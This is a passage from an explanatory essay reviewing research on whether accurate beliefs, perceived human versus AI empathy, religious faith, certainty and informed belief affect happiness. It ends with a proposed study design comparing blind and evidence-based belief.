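People whose expectations closely matched their results did best. The error is the expectation minus the result, so a man who always expects to be better off, which counts as 1, and whose results average 0.2, has an error of 0.8. The most optimistic people were 13.5% less satisfied with life than realists, and the most pessimistic were 21.8% less satisfied. On a questionnaire about psychological distress, these optimists scored 11.8% higher than realists, and these pessimists 37.2% higher.

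De Meza and Dawson suggest two explanations. The optimists may have been disappointed repeatedly, as Sydney was in the game, while the pessimists repeatedly felt dread. People with false beliefs about money may also make worse decisions, such as saving too little or turning down a good opportunity.

The results don't quite show that perfect accuracy is best. On the distress questionnaire, the best point on the fitted curve was a forecast error of 0.27, which is mildly optimistic. The percentages describe the ends of the curve, where there are few people. People with untroubled lives may also find their finances easier to predict. De Meza and Dawson found no evidence that an increase in a person's wellbeing made their forecasts more accurate, but a survey can't rule out every explanation of this kind. The comparison does suggest that extreme pessimism is worse than extreme optimism.

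These findings may conflict less with Dufner's than they seem to, because the two concern different kinds of belief. Someone who expects to be richer next year finds out within a year whether she was right, but someone who thinks she is unusually kind may never get a clear answer, so her belief can please her for decades without leading to disappointment. If this explains the difference, flattering beliefs should do more harm the more often the facts contradict them.

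A related claim is that depressed people see the world more accurately than others. In 1979 Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson had students repeatedly choose whether to press a button, then estimate how much control they had over a green light. In some versions they had none. Students who weren't depressed often thought they had some control, especially when the light came on frequently or brought them money, while depressed students were closer to the truth. Psychologists called this depressive realism, and it seemed to support Taylor and Brown, since the people without the illusion were the unhappy ones.

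*Illusions of causality* suggests that depressed people judge their control over the light more accurately because they press the button less often. If the light comes on in three-quarters of 40 trials whatever anyone does, a student who presses 36 times will see it follow her press about 27 times and have only four chances to notice that it also comes on when she doesn't press. A student who presses 20 times has 20 trials of each kind to compare. *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* develops this account and acknowledges that the effect doesn't always replicate. On this view, the students' accuracy about the light doesn't show that depressed people are more realistic in general.

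It now looks doubtful that depressed people see things more accurately than others. Michael Moore and David Fresco combined 75 studies in 2012 and found a difference of only 0.07 standard deviations between the two groups. In a preregistered 2022 study, Amelia Dev, Don Moore and colleagues gave 246 online workers and 134 students a test of overconfidence and the button task, which measures how well people judge their own control over an outcome. People with more symptoms of depression were no more accurate on either. An older study by David Dunning and Amber Story found the reverse of the expected effect. Depressed students expected less of the coming months than others did, but their months went so badly that their predictions were still more over-optimistic. So there is little reason to fear that seeing things accurately makes people depressed.

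### The same message from a person or an AI

In most of these studies, people with different beliefs also led different lives. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving everyone the same message and changing only who they believe wrote it. Language models have made such experiments easy, because they can write sympathetic replies that readers readily believe came from a person.

In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, people received replies from either a person or an AI and were told, correctly or not, which had written them. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human ones did, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that in an experiment of this kind, the two effects cancelled out when people were always told the true author,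 and they felt equally heard by AI and human writers.

In *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025), 6,282 people across nine studies described an emotional situation and received a sympathetic reply labelled as coming from a person or an AI. An AI wrote all the replies, but people who thought a person had written theirs found it more supportive and had more positive and fewer negative feelings. Some suspected, without prompting, that the supposed human had used an AI, and they also found the reply less comforting. The results held for short and long replies, different delays and several language models.

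The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care. That makes sense if part of the comfort comes from learning that somebody cares. "I'm so sorry, that must have hurt" shows this only if someone is sorry, so a reader who thinks an AI wrote it may agree with it and still not learn that anybody cares.

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* found that people rated advice 0.27 standard deviations more empathic when they believed a human had written it. The effect is not large. A randomly chosen reader in the "human" group would give a higher rating than one in the "AI" group about 58% of the time. The "human" label also made the advice seem more reliable, but no easier to understand. Some of the effect on empathy ratings may therefore come from a general distrust of AI and have little to do with whether the writer seemed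 to care.

The belief that an AI is listening can also help. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, ran six studies with 3,341 American adults on support after small unpleasant experiences, such as a rude remark. People were less afraid of being judged when they thought the support came from an AI, and this improved how they felt afterwards. They also expected so little empathy from an AI that it often showed more than they expected, which made its support seem more effective. This resembles a prediction error in Rutledge's game, although here people compared the reply with what they thought an AI could do.

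The two sets of results are consistent if people want different things at different times. Someone who has embarrassed herself at work may mostly want to avoid being judged, so an AI seems safe, while someone whose father has died may mostly want another person to share her grief. Raveendhran and Foulk studied only minor upsets and measured feelings straight after the conversation, so we can learn little about grief from their findings. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026) finds that people given a choice tend to prefer a human, even though they rate the AI's replies as more empathic.

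### Happiness that rests on a false belief

The readers in Rubin's studies who felt most comforted were the ones the researchers had deceived. They felt better because they wrongly believed that a person who cared about their trouble had written to them. A questionnaire records their comfort just as it would comfort from a real friend. If wellbeing depends only on how people feel, they were better off than readers who knew the truth.

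Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is the best-known argument against the view that only experience matters for wellbeing. He imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Someone connected to it would float in a tank while seeming to write a great novel or make a friend, and would not know that none of it was happening. Nozick thought we would not plug in for life, because we want to write the novel and not only to have the experience of writing it. If only experience mattered, plugging in would be the best thing a person could do for herself, so our reluctance suggests that something else matters too.

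Most people do refuse, but perhaps partly because they are attached to the life they already have. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking students to imagine an official telling them that they had been in such a machine all along and could now leave. When he said nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay. When he said that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 87% did. Even when he said that they were really millionaire artists in Monaco, half chose to stay.

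If people refused to enter Nozick's machine only because they valued contact with reality, nearly everyone should have chosen to leave De Brigard's, but only about half of the students said they would. The common reaction to Nozick's story is therefore weaker evidence that people value contact with reality than it first appears. It is still some evidence, because the students who chose to leave would have given up a familiar life for a real world they knew nothing about. People who thought that only experience mattered would have had no reason to take that risk.

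What people choose can also differ from what is good for them. A mother might refuse the machine because her children need her, even though she agrees that she would have a better time inside. Nozick tried to rule this out by letting everyone else plug in too, but people may forget this when they answer. Someone who thinks only experience matters can therefore argue that the refusal reflects what people care about, which may include much besides their own wellbeing.

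In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), the philosopher L. W. Sumner defended a position between these two. He thought that wellbeing is being happy with one's life, but only if the happiness is authentic, which requires it to be informed and to reflect the person's own values. His example is a woman who has relied for years on the devotion of a partner who was deceiving her. Before she found out, she would have said that her life was going well. Afterwards, she may decide that those years were worthless, or she may think that she was happy then, whatever he was doing. Sumner leaves this judgement to her, so a false belief undermines her wellbeing only if learning the truth would change how she feels about her life.

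On this account, if one of Rubin's readers learned that an AI had written the reply and said that it had helped her all the same, her comfort would count, but it would not if she felt foolish and took no more comfort from it. Likewise, students who would stay in De Brigard's machine after learning about it could be living well there, but those who would be horrified could not. Someone who thinks that knowledge or real friendship is good for people in itself will find this too permissive, because a person who doesn't mind being deceived still lacks the friend she thought she had.

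Sumner's test is also hard to apply, because people's reactions to bad news aren't always a fair judgement on the past. The deceived woman may be so angry in the first month that she can see nothing good in ten years of her life, and feel differently later. The test also requires someone who knows the truth. A friend can tell her about her partner, but if a widow takes comfort in believing that she will see her husband again after death, nobody can tell her whether she is right.

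## Whether religious faith and informed belief make people happier

A widow who hopes to see her husband again may also go to church, pray and have friends in the congregation who bring her dinner. If she is happier than a neighbour who does none of this, the reason might be her belief in an afterlife, how sure she is of it, the company or the prayers. Her happiness could also have come first, since a widow who becomes very depressed may stop going to church.

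### What surveys find

*A Meta-Analysis of Religion/Spirituality and Life Satisfaction* (Yaden, Batz-Barbarich and colleagues, 2022) combined 256 sets of results from 666,085 people. The overall correlation between religion or spirituality and life satisfaction was 0.18, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The paper also gives separate figures for different aspects of religion.

| What the studies measured | Correlation with life satisfaction | Sets of results | People |
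|---|---|---|---|
| Religious belief and affiliation | 0.16 | 124 | 427,834 |
| Attending services | 0.11 | 56 | 187,724 |
| Prayer and similar practices | 0.14 | 22 | 13,780 |
| Spirituality | 0.30 | 34 | 24,447 |
| Religious or spiritual experiences | 0.29 | 20 | 12,300 |

A correlation of 0.18 means that about 3% of the variation in life satisfaction is associated with differences in religion. If both follow a bell curve and we pick two people at random, the more religious one will also be more satisfied about 56% of the time. The true correlation is probably lower, because small studies reported larger correlations than big ones, which suggests that some weaker results were never published.

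The high figures for spirituality and spiritual experiences need particular caution. A common questionnaire about such experiences asks people how often they feel deep inner peace, and those who often do will probably also say they are satisfied with their lives. Yaden and colleagues excluded some questionnaires because of this kind of overlap with wellbeing, but kept this one. The table also has no row for certainty, and its first row combines believing with belonging to a religion.

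Woodberry, Johnson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Religious centrality across 22 countries* that most studies of how central religion is to people's lives survey people only once, and that many use Western samples. The Global Flourishing Study has begun to address the second limitation by surveying 202,898 people in 22 countries. Its measure of flourishing averages people's answers, from 0 to 10, about happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and money. According to *The Global Flourishing Study* (2025), people who never attended religious services averaged 6.86, and those who attended more than once a week averaged 7.67. This difference of 0.81 is nearly half a standard deviation, based on figures in *A cross-sectional analysis of male versus female flourishing*, and is larger than the difference between employees (7.20) and the unemployed (6.51).

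This result looks much stronger than a correlation of 0.11 partly because it compares the two ends of the scale. The flourishing measure also includes things closely related to churchgoing. Someone who sees the same people every week has more chances to form good relationships, and a person in poor health may be unable to get to a service. The averages also don't adjust for age, and older people flourished more.

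### Why the link depends on where people live

Diener, Tay and Myers, in *The Religion Paradox* (2011), used surveys of more than 350,000 people to study why people in rich countries are leaving religion if it makes them happier. In places where life was hard, with widespread hunger and low life expectancy, religious people were happier than non-religious people. They also had more social support, felt more respected and had a stronger sense of purpose. Where life was comfortable, the two groups were about equally happy. Religious people were also happier than others in religious countries but not in secular ones.

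A study of almost 200,000 people in 11 European countries, which msnbc.com reported in *Why Religion Makes Only Some of Us Happy*, found the same pattern for self-esteem and psychological adjustment. Jochen Gebauer and his colleagues used data from a dating site, so the sample was mostly single people, though that seems unlikely to explain why religion mattered in Turkey and Poland but not in Sweden.

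Polish believers benefit more from believing in God than Swedish believers do, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from how other people treat believers rather than from belief alone. A widow's faith gives her something in common with her neighbours in a religious town, but may make her seem a little odd in a secular one. Hardship could add to the benefit, because a congregation that hands out food matters more where there is no welfare state.

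These results also explain why religious people tend to be happier than others but religious places tend to be less happy, a puzzle that the psychologist David Myers discusses for Macmillan Learning. Suppose that 80% of people in a poor country are religious, and that they rate their lives 5.5 on average while the rest average 5. In a rich country of the same size, 20% are religious and both groups average 7. The poor country averages 5.4 overall, so the more religious country is less happy. If a researcher pooled everyone, religious people would average 5.8 and the others 6.6, although religious people are not less happy than others in either country. A comparison of believers and non-believers is therefore of little use unless it accounts for where they live.

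### Friends in the congregation

In *Religion, Social Networks, and Life Satisfaction* (2010), Lim and Putnam investigated which part of religious life is associated with life satisfaction. They surveyed about 3,000 Americans in 2006 and many of them again a year later. The questions covered public worship and private religion, such as how often people prayed, read scripture or felt God's love (Scientific American, *Are Believers Really Happier Than Atheists?*).

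Lim and Putnam found that 33% of people who attended services every week and had three to five close friends in the congregation rated their satisfaction at the top of a ten-point scale. Among weekly attenders with no close friends there, 19% did, the same share as among people who never attended. Among those who attended only a few times a year but had three to five friends in the congregation, the share was 23%. Private prayer and people's feelings about God made little difference once Lim and Putnam accounted for attendance and friendships.

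Friendships at church went with greater satisfaction only among people whose religion was an important part of their identity, so a lonely atheist who joined a church for the company might not become more satisfied. The Wilson Quarterly (2011) quotes Lim and Putnam as saying that "praying together seems to be better than either bowling together or praying alone". Belief may still matter, then, because it gives the friendships a significance they would lack at a bowling club.

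The study is better than a single survey because it followed the same people over time, but a year is short and the study did not assign friends at random. Cheerful people make friends more easily in any congregation. Lonely people may also stop attending because nobody talks to them, and they would then be counted as dissatisfied non-attenders.

### Testing whether religion is the cause

Graham and Crown, in *Religion and wellbeing around the world*, ask whether religion makes people happier or whether happier people are more likely to have faith. Studies that measure religion first and wellbeing later can help answer this. Garssen, Visser and Pool (2021), in *Does Spirituality or Religion Positively Affect Mental Health?*, combined 48 such studies and found a small positive effect on mental health. For life satisfaction, the correlation was 0.10 across only nine samples. These results make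 it less likely that happiness explains the whole link, but something else, such as a stable family, could still lead to both faith and later happiness.

Campante and Yanagizawa-Drott (2015), in *Does Religion Affect Economic Growth and Happiness?*, studied Ramadan fasting, a religious practice whose strictness varies for reasons unrelated to people's moods. Muslims fast from dawn to sunset during Ramadan, which moves through the seasons over about 33 years because the Islamic calendar follows the moon. The fast is longer in Turkey than in Bangladesh, which is nearer the equator, when Ramadan falls in the northern summer, and shorter when it falls in winter. The difference is at most about 1.4 hours a day.

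They used the answers of about 70,000 Muslims to the World Values Survey between 1981 and 2014. In simplified form, their model was:

P(happy) = country effect + year effect + β × ln(hours of fasting) + personal characteristics

The country effect accounts for lasting differences between countries, since Turks may always be happier than Bangladeshis, and the year effect accounts for events that affect everyone. The estimate of β was about 0.5. A fast that is 10% longer therefore raises the chance that a Muslim reports being happy by 0.5 × ln(1.1), or about 5 percentage points. The researchers found no such effect on non-Muslims in non-Muslim countries, as one would expect if fasting is the cause. Most people took the survey outside Ramadan, so the effect isn't just relief at breaking the fast.

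Longer fasts also slowed economic growth in Muslim countries, by roughly one percentage point for the difference in fasting length between Turkey and Bangladesh. People therefore became happier despite becoming relatively poorer. Campante and Yanagizawa-Drott explain this by treating religion as a club whose members benefit from each other's commitment. Demanding requirements drive away people who would take part only occasionally, which makes membership more rewarding for those who stay. In line with this explanation, longer fasts reduced active membership of religious organisations. People whose background suggested weaker commitment went to the mosque less often, while those who were probably more committed went more often. Some of those who left joined other kinds of group, which might have suited them better.

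This is the best evidence that a religious practice can raise happiness. By the same calculation, though, a fast that is 10% longer raises life satisfaction by nearly 0.6 points on a ten-point scale, more than half the 0.92-point gap between employees and people looking for work in *Exploring associations of three evaluative subjective wellbeing measures*, another report from the Global Flourishing Study. That seems a lot for an extra hour or so without food each day, for one month of the year. The length of the fast also varies only between countries and years, so the 70,000 answers amount to far fewer than 70,000 independent tests. The direction of the effect is therefore easier to believe than its size. Everyone in the sample was already a Muslim, so the study tested the effect of a demanding practice, not of belief in Islam.

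David Clingingsmith, Asim Khwaja and Michael Kremer (2009) compared the winners and losers of a Pakistani lottery for places on the Hajj, the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca. The pilgrimage had no effect on life satisfaction, and women who went showed more signs of distress afterwards.

Evidence about religious services comes from American states that repealed laws keeping shops closed on Sundays. In 2011 Danny Cohen-Zada and William Sander found that white women went to church less after the repeal and became less happy. They found no clear decline in happiness among men. But some of these women probably had to start working on Sundays, and losing a shared day off could make a family less happy whether or not it used to go to church.

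Jane Cooley Fruehwirth, Sriya Iyer and Anwen Zhang (2019) studied how religiosity affects depression in American teenagers. They compared pupils at the same school who happened to have more or fewer religious classmates, because religious classmates tend to make a teenager more religious. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in religiosity reduced the chance of depression by about 11%. Friendships and school activities did not protect teenagers against stress in the same way, which counts against the view that religion helps only by providing company. Their method assumes that religious classmates affect a pupil's mood only by changing her religiosity. They checked several other ways classmates might affect mood, but religious classmates might also be kinder or more sober, which could help her in ways that are hard to measure.

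### A religious programme in the Philippines

The most direct way to find out whether religion causes happiness is to assign it at random. Bryan, Choi and Karlan (2021), in *Randomizing religion*, came close to doing this with thousands of very poor households in the Philippines. International Care Ministries, an evangelical Protestant charity, ran a four-month programme there, Transform. According to J-PAL's *Belief Systems and Poverty Alleviation in the Philippines*, the programme combined training in health, earning a living and religious values.

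The researchers had the charity give some communities the whole programme, some only the religious lessons, some only the practical ones and some nothing. This let them measure what the religious lessons added, with and without the practical training. Six months after the programme ended, the households that had received the religious lessons were more religious and earned more. The researchers thought they might have earned more because they had become more persistent. But these households did not differ significantly from the comparison group in life satisfaction, food security or total consumption. They also ranked themselves lower economically than the comparison group did, even though their incomes had risen.

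After 30 months, the lessons no longer affected how strong people's faith was, but they still affected which church people belonged to, with more Protestants and fewer Catholics.

The result for life satisfaction is easy to overread. Suppose the lessons raised people's religiosity by 0.1 standard deviations, and that the correlation of 0.16 in the meta-analysis were entirely due to religion making people satisfied. Life satisfaction would then rise by 0.1 × 0.16, or 0.016 standard deviations. The usual formula for how many people a trial needs is:

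people per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the difference in standard deviations, and the other numbers give the trial an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual level of significance. With d = 0.016, the trial would need about 61,000 people in each group. So Bryan and colleagues could easily have missed an effect of the size that surveys suggest. Their result does count against the hope that a few months of religious teaching will make poor families much more satisfied with their lives.

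### Certainty and doubt

Surveys of believers usually group the devout with the doubtful. *Who Benefits from Religion?* (Mochon, Norton and Ariely, 2011) separated them and found that fervent believers were happier than people with no religion, but people with weak religious beliefs were less happy than atheists and agnostics. This could help explain why people leave religion, since someone whose faith is fading may get little out of going to church and feel better once she stops.

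Luke Galen and James Kloet studied certainty more directly in the same year by comparing church members with members of a secular organisation in Michigan. Confident believers and confident atheists both had higher wellbeing than people who were unsure. The gap narrowed when the researchers accounted for age, social support and similar factors, but it didn't disappear.

If this is right, comparing believers with everyone else attributes some of the benefit of certainty to religion, because "everyone else" includes people who are unsure as well as firm atheists. But certainty alone doesn't explain Mochon's results, since agnostics are unsure whether God exists and were still happier than weak believers. Perhaps being unsure does little harm to someone who has stopped expecting an answer, but more to someone who recites a creed every Sunday and wonders whether she means it. Neal Krause and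 colleagues (1999) found that American Presbyterians with more religious doubts were more distressed, though the link was weaker among older people.

The U shape could also come from how people fill in questionnaires. Some people like to choose the ends of a scale. They will say they are absolutely certain there is a God, or absolutely certain there isn't. Since most people are fairly happy, those who favor the ends will also tend to choose "very happy" over "quite happy". Depression could produce the same pattern by making people doubt everything, including their religion. To rule out these explanations, researchers would have to make people more or less certain and see whether their mood changed.

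Medicine provides something like this test. Huntington's disease is a fatal inherited illness, and the child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of getting it. In 1992 Sandi Wiggins and colleagues reported on 135 Canadians in a programme that offered an early genetic test for the disease. The test couldn't give complete certainty, but it greatly raised or lowered most people's estimated risk. A year later, as expected, the people whose risk had fallen were doing better than those who still didn't know. But the 37 people whose risk had gone up were also less depressed and had higher wellbeing than those who still didn't know.

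Applying this to religion would be rash, because the people in the programme had chosen to join it, and some of those who remained uncertain had decided against being tested. But it does show that people can sometimes live more easily with terrible news than with uncertainty. If certainty is good for people, they don't necessarily need faith to get it, since the people tested here became more certain through a laboratory result.

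### Schooling, information and open-mindedness

Informed belief is harder to study than religion because no survey asks people how well-founded their beliefs are. Researchers often use years of schooling instead. In the Global Flourishing Study, people with up to eight years of schooling rated their life satisfaction at 6.84 on average, those with nine to 15 years at 6.83, and those with 16 or more at 7.00. The gap between the top and bottom groups is only 0.06 standard deviations, much smaller than the gap in flourishing between people who never attend religious services and those who attend most often.

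Changes to the school-leaving age have served as natural experiments on the effects of schooling. Philip Oreopoulos (2007) studied such changes in Britain, Canada and the United States, and found that people who had to stay at school longer were less likely to be unhappy as adults. They also earned more and were less likely to be in poor health or out of work. But Mauricio Avendano and colleagues (2020) studied Britain's 1972 increase in the leaving age from 15 to 16, and found that the extra year led to more depression in adulthood. They suggest that keeping teenagers in school may harm those who are doing badly there.

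More schooling doesn't reliably make people happier, and where it does, better-informed beliefs may not be the reason. An Australian study by Nattavudh Powdthavee and colleagues (2015) tried to separate the ways education might affect life satisfaction. Education was associated with higher life satisfaction through income, work, marriage, children and health. The remaining association, which would include any effect of knowledge itself, was negative. This may be because education raises people's expectations, as players in Rutledge's gambling game felt worse when they had expected more. But the remainder is weak evidence about the effect of knowledge, because it also includes the effects of everything the researchers didn't measure.

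A better test is to give people accurate information and see how they feel. David Card and colleagues (2012) told a random selection of University of California employees about a website that listed everyone's salary. Those who earned less than was typical for their department and occupation became less satisfied with their pay and their jobs, while those who earned more became no more satisfied. In Norway, tax records became easy to search online in 2001, so people could look up their neighbours' incomes. Ricardo Perez-Truglia (2020) found that the gap in happiness between richer and poorer Norwegians then grew by 29%.

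These people had acquired well-founded beliefs, and whether they felt better or worse depended on what the beliefs were about. An employee who discovers that she is underpaid may still be better off in the long run if she asks for a rise or leaves, but a survey taken a few days later can't measure that.

Open-mindedness might matter more than information. Igor Grossmann and colleagues (2013) asked 241 Americans to talk about social conflicts and scored how wisely they reasoned, including whether they recognised the limits of their knowledge and considered other people's points of view. Those who scored higher were more satisfied with their lives, had better relationships and brooded less. Intelligence was unrelated to wellbeing. The study can't show whether wise reasoning or wellbeing comes first. A woman who admits that she may have misunderstood her sister may have fewer quarrels as a result,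 but it is also easier to be fair to a sister when life is going well.

Grossmann and colleagues found that people reasoned more wisely about conflicts after keeping a diary in the third person for a month ("Why did she get angry?" instead of "Why did I get angry?"). A larger trial of this kind that also measured life satisfaction before and after could test whether open-mindedness makes people happier.

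This is consistent with the findings on certainty, because a person can be sure that God exists, or that he doesn't, and still be humble about who was at fault in a family argument.

### Beliefs that make people less happy

What a religion teaches can matter as much as how firmly people believe it. Yaden and colleagues cite research in which people who thought a lot about divine punishment were more anxious, and people who saw God as angry generally did worse than those who saw him as loving. Pursuit of Happiness, a website about the science of wellbeing, describes a review of 152 long-term studies of depression. Religion or spirituality predicted a modestly better course in about half of them, but people who felt abandoned or punished by God tended to be more depressed.

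Azim Shariff and Lara Aknin (2014) compared belief in heaven with belief in hell. Many people believe in both, so the researchers separated the two statistically. Belief in heaven was associated with greater happiness and belief in hell with less, both between countries and between individuals. In an experiment, people who wrote about hell felt worse afterwards than people who wrote about heaven or an everyday topic. The experiment reminded people of hell but didn't change whether they believed in it. Still, it makes it more plausible that fear of hell lowers people's mood, and that the association isn't only due to unhappy people being more likely to believe in hell.

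Conspiracy theories don't seem to relieve people's anxiety, even though they offer a simple explanation for frightening events. Luisa Liekefett and colleagues (2023) questioned two groups of people repeatedly, 405 in one study and 1,012 in the other. Those who believed more in conspiracies were on average more anxious. After a person's belief grew stronger, their anxiety stayed about the same in the larger study and rose in the smaller one.

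That result leaves open whether giving up the belief would help. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had Americans talk with a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, about a conspiracy theory they believed. The model responded to the specific evidence they gave. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. A similar experiment could also track participants' anxiety and life satisfaction. They might be relieved to learn that nobody is plotting against them, or they might lose the online friends who shared the theory.

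### Comparing blind with well-founded belief

No published study appears to compare the happiness of people who hold a belief blindly with that of people who hold the same belief for good reasons. A difference in happiness between churchgoers and graduates could come from how they formed their beliefs, but it could also come from what they believe or from the many other ways the two groups usually differ.

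Some studies have compared different ways of holding the same religion. In 1993 Richard Ryan, Scott Rigby and Kristi King asked Christians why they practised their faith. Those who personally valued it tended to have better mental health, while those who practised it from guilt or to win approval tended to have worse. Daniel Batson had earlier described a "quest" approach to religion, in which people welcome doubts and keep asking questions. People who take this approach haven't generally been happier, although it sounds closer to well-educated belief. Neither distinction concerns evidence, since someone might value her faith wholeheartedly after years of studying the arguments or without ever having looked at them.

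Religion is also a difficult subject for such a study, because people disagree about what would count as evidence for God. A plainer belief would work better, for example "My tap water is safe to drink". A study could go roughly like this:

1. Researchers choose homes where the water really is safe, so that everyone who believes it is right.
2. At random, they send half of the households a laboratory report on their own tap, and the other half a cheerful leaflet that gives no evidence.
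3. They adjust the wording beforehand, in a trial run with other people, until the report and the leaflet make people equally confident.
4. They ask people several times a day how they feel, and every few months how satisfied they are with their lives.
5. They later show everyone the same piece of contrary evidence, such as an old report of a fault at the waterworks, see who changes her mind, and then explain that the fault has been repaired.

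The third step is needed because a report would otherwise probably make people more certain than a leaflet would, and any difference in happiness might come from that certainty. Comparing only the people in each group who ended up 95% sure wouldn't solve this, because the people a leaflet convinces may be unusually trusting, and trusting people may be happier anyway.

The last step identifies blind belief, which forms without good evidence and persists despite good evidence against it. This is the hardest part of the design because researchers can't randomly assign stubbornness the way they can assign the report. Studying many beliefs in each person partly solves this problem. If a person holds some beliefs blindly and others on good evidence, researchers can compare how that person feels on days when each kind comes to mind, and general temperament can't explain the difference.

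By the formula above, such a study would need nearly 1,600 people in each group to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. It would need more if the researchers wanted to look separately at those who resisted the contrary evidence.

As long as nothing challenged the belief, the two groups might well be equally happy, because someone who is sure that her water is safe has no reason to worry about it, whatever made her sure. A difference is more likely when the neighbours get stomach aches. The woman with the laboratory report can check its date and order another test. A woman who believed the leaflet, but not blindly, may start to worry. The blind believer feels fine and keeps drinking the water. If it is still safe, she has avoided some worry, but if it isn't, she may be the last person in the street to stop. Researchers who recorded only how people felt that week would conclude that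 blind belief had been good for her.
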